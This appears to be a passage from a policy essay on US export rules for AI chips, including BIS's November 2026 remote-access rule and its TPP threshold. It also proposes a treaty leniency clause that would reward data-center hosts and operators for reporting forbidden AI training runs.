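Approval for both G42 and Core42 expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gives notice otherwise. The condition of becoming a US company appears in the rule's introduction but not in the binding note on the expiry date, so meeting it might not be enough without a notice from BIS.

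Missing the deadline might not hurt G42 much. Unlisted buyers in the UAE need licenses, but BIS starts with a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The deadline gives Washington an occasion to ask questions, but it seems to be a weaker threat than the date suggests. Humain is more exposed. The political economist June Park told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke the Saudi license for a particular product or user.

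Just Security warned in July that the new terms would remove the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of data centers in the UAE, because Washington had imposed those limits through the licenses it was now giving up. But the July rule kept separate controls on who uses the chips and how, and in November BIS added one for remote access. That control applies in the UAE, even to companies on the list. If OpenAI and Oracle rented a large block of Stargate UAE to a Chinese company, the rental would need a license, even though they had imported the chips without one.

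Neither rule would stop OpenAI from training a model above an agreed limit in Abu Dhabi. Both control who gets the chips and who uses them, but not the size of a training run. If an American developer exceeded the limit at a declared site, the host and operator would therefore have no violation of US rules to report.

### The November rule on remote access

BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows that chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 23 other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

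TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100s in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP measures the chips' peak speed, whereas a treaty limit in FLOP would apply to the total computation they performed. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s would stay below the American threshold but could pass the MIRI ceiling in about six weeks at 40% utilization.

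The developer could not avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips at each of five sites if the sites were networked to work as one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS counts such linked data centers together. The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company, so an operator has to ask whom its customers are training models for. An AI agreement would need both provisions, because a developer could otherwise split a forbidden training run across several sites or have a friendly company rent the machines.

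#### Silence as a warning sign

The supplier has to collect information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns and controls them. If the data center doesn't provide enough, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A supplier such as Nvidia would then have to resolve the doubt or get a license before shipping. An operator that withholds information about a tenant therefore risks its next delivery, even if nobody proves that the tenant did anything wrong.

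This makes the chip supplier a kind of inspector paid by the company it inspects, and the arrangement helps only while the operator needs more chips. The rule partly covers that gap by treating a change of customer as a new transfer. An operator that already has its chips and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP needs its own license, even if it bought the chips secondhand (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But BIS would have to learn of the change, and the operator of a fully equipped data center in Johor has little reason to report it.

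Work that only recommends products or content to users is exempt, which could help companies like ByteDance. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power the customer gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a license for recommendation work after 90 days. Even if BIS resolves this, someone would have to verify that the machines were recommending videos rather than training a chatbot. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem telling permitted work from a forbidden training run.

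#### An incomplete offer of leniency

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Counted from November 19, that period ends on February 17, 2027. To apply, they have to reveal the customer. Legal 500 notes that the rule doesn't specify what happens to a data center that applies but doesn't receive a license in time. An operator could report itself, lose the tenant and still face "future export restrictions". Some operators will probably end the contract quietly instead of applying.

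Older contracts also carry a risk, because BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered chips supplied for a Chinese company's remote use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this position with some disbelief. On this reading, the rule applied if the Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of the site's computing. BIS advises companies that broke the rule to submit a "voluntary self disclosure", which normally lowers the penalty under US export law but doesn't guarantee immunity.

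BIS had earlier told cloud companies nearly the opposite. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's former position that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it once doubted it had that authority. Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past contracts "contestable".

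An operator that rented most of a hall to a Chinese company in 2024 therefore has to choose between confessing to something it may have thought lawful and hoping that BIS never asks. This matters to anyone drafting a leniency clause, because a promise of leniency is worth much less if the agency that makes it can later change its mind about what was legal.

#### Pressure on host governments

Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license regardless of who the tenants are, unless the recipient belongs to a US company. Suppliers must report these exempt shipments to BIS each month, listing the buyer, the destination, the type and number of chips, and their total processing performance (TPP), according to the National Law Review (2026). Over time, the reports would form a partial record of American-owned chips in the five countries, which inspectors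 could use if the US government agreed to share it.

The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or blacklisting. Host governments also have an incentive to cooperate, because when BIS decides on a license for one of the five countries, it considers how well that country enforces export controls and works with BIS. Malaysia could therefore hope that reporting a tenant would bring its operators more chips. Of the treaties and rules discussed here, this licensing rule comes closest to rewarding a host that reports its own tenant, but the host's record is only one factor in a case-by-case decision, so Malaysia couldn't count on the reward.

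### A leniency clause for hosted sites

An AI agreement could turn these vague incentives into a firm promise. One possible procedure, with invented deadlines, would go like this:

1. A party to a breach contacts the inspecting body in confidence and receives a time-stamped place in line.
2. It has two weeks to hand over its evidence. Employees who may be in danger leave the host country during this time.
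3. Inspectors compare the evidence with the site's power use, rental records and chips.
4. If they confirm the breach, the first applicant receives immunity in every member country, and a reward unless it started the breach.
5. A later applicant gets a smaller discount, and only if its evidence fills a gap in the case.

Operators, landlords, chip suppliers, developers and host governments could all apply. A company and the government that controls it would share one place in line, so that the UAE and G42 could not take both first and second place. Applications should stay open after inspectors begin asking questions, since cartel members often confess only then, but these late applicants should receive a smaller reward. Employees would need a separate line with their own rewards, so that an operator could not deprive its technician of a reward by applying first.

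The inspecting body could cancel only the agreement's own penalties, so members would have to pass laws that bind their prosecutors, export agencies and civil courts. At Stargate UAE, laws in two countries would cover most of the risk of punishment. In Johor, with a Chinese tenant and a Singaporean cloud company, at least four countries would need such laws, because Malaysia, China, Singapore and the United States could each punish someone.

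No single government should be able to block immunity. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention offer a model, because they go ahead unless a large majority objects. Under the same rule, the United States and China would both have to object to stop immunity in the MIRI draft's two-member council. The decision should also rest on the law as the agency explained it at the time of the conduct, so that no one could repeat what BIS did with the 2023 rule.

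#### Chips for a host that reports

Access to chips matters more to a host government than immunity. If a host reported an American developer, US officials might delay its next license application for a year without calling the delay a punishment. The July rule gives the Commerce secretary 30 days to decide whether to add a company to the UAE list. A leniency clause could set the same deadline for a reporting host's orders and let the chips ship if the deadline passed without a decision. Chips already at the site could stay there, and a new tenant could use them under inspection.

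The guarantee would have to be worth a lot. In the invented example used earlier for the condition for silence, at a 10% chance of detection, the developer could pay the host up to $420 million and still keep the operator quiet. Silence would then be worth $570 million to the host and reporting $250 million, so guaranteed chips and any reward would together have to add more than $320 million to the value of reporting. If the developer's home government secretly approved the breach, it could offer more than that, and it might also control the chips. If that government were the United States, its guarantee would be worth little to the UAE. China or another member would then have to promise replacements, and Chinese chips might not be good enough.

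#### Getting employees out

An operator with foreign staff can withdraw them more easily, because they rotate home all the time. Oracle could bring its Abu Dhabi engineers back to the United States over two weeks without attracting much attention, as long as treaty members had issued visas for the engineers' families in advance. The operator would file the evidence from abroad, and inspectors would visit only after everyone had left.

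Emirati employees would be much harder to protect, since their parents and houses would stay behind if they were evacuated. The host could promise in the agreement not to punish them, but they could put little trust in that promise if the host was part of the breach. Secrecy would probably protect them better than evacuation. They could give their evidence during the routine visits to inspectors that Baker and colleagues propose, and inspectors could attribute the discovery to a power reading to hide the source.

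### Objections

False reports are the most practical worry. A cloud company might accuse a rival, or a host might accuse a tenant it wanted to remove after a quarrel. Honest mistakes could be even more common. Suppose operators watch 1,000 permitted runs and 5 forbidden ones with software that is wrong 5% of the time. They would flag about 50 permitted runs and probably all 5 forbidden ones, so about nine in ten reports would be wrong. The reward therefore has to wait until inspectors confirm the breach, and a software alarm alone shouldn't be enough to open a case. Penalties for deliberate lies would help against rivals, but they should not apply to mistakes, or operators would stop reporting anything they weren't sure of. Innocent developers would still have to open their records occasionally, a burden no clause can fully remove.

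Host governments could rightly object that the clause limits their sovereignty, since it lets a foreign body make deals with companies on their soil and help witnesses leave. But hosts have accepted similar limits before. Five NATO countries let Soviet officers inspect bases on their territory because they wanted the missiles gone, and countries that want American chips already accept American conditions on them. None of the five NATO countries had to allow the evacuation of staff, so the comparison is weaker for that part of the clause. If a host refused only that part, the agreement could still work for foreign operators, whose staff can leave anyway. If a host refused the whole clause, the other members would have a reason to inspect it more often.

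Paying people who broke the rules is also unfair. A host could help set up a breach in order to report it, as some students seem to have done with cartels. To make this unprofitable, the agreement could keep the reward below the penalties on the other participants and refuse it to anyone who had proposed the breach or had already collected a reward. A developer that started the breach should still be able to get immunity, because excluding ringleaders from leniency can backfire.

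Letting a host that reports a breach keep what the developer paid it would probably produce more reports than making it give the money back. If the host had to return the money, each payment would give it another reason to keep quiet, and a host that had taken money for three years would be the least likely to talk. But letting the host keep the money would look terrible and might be hard to get through any parliament.
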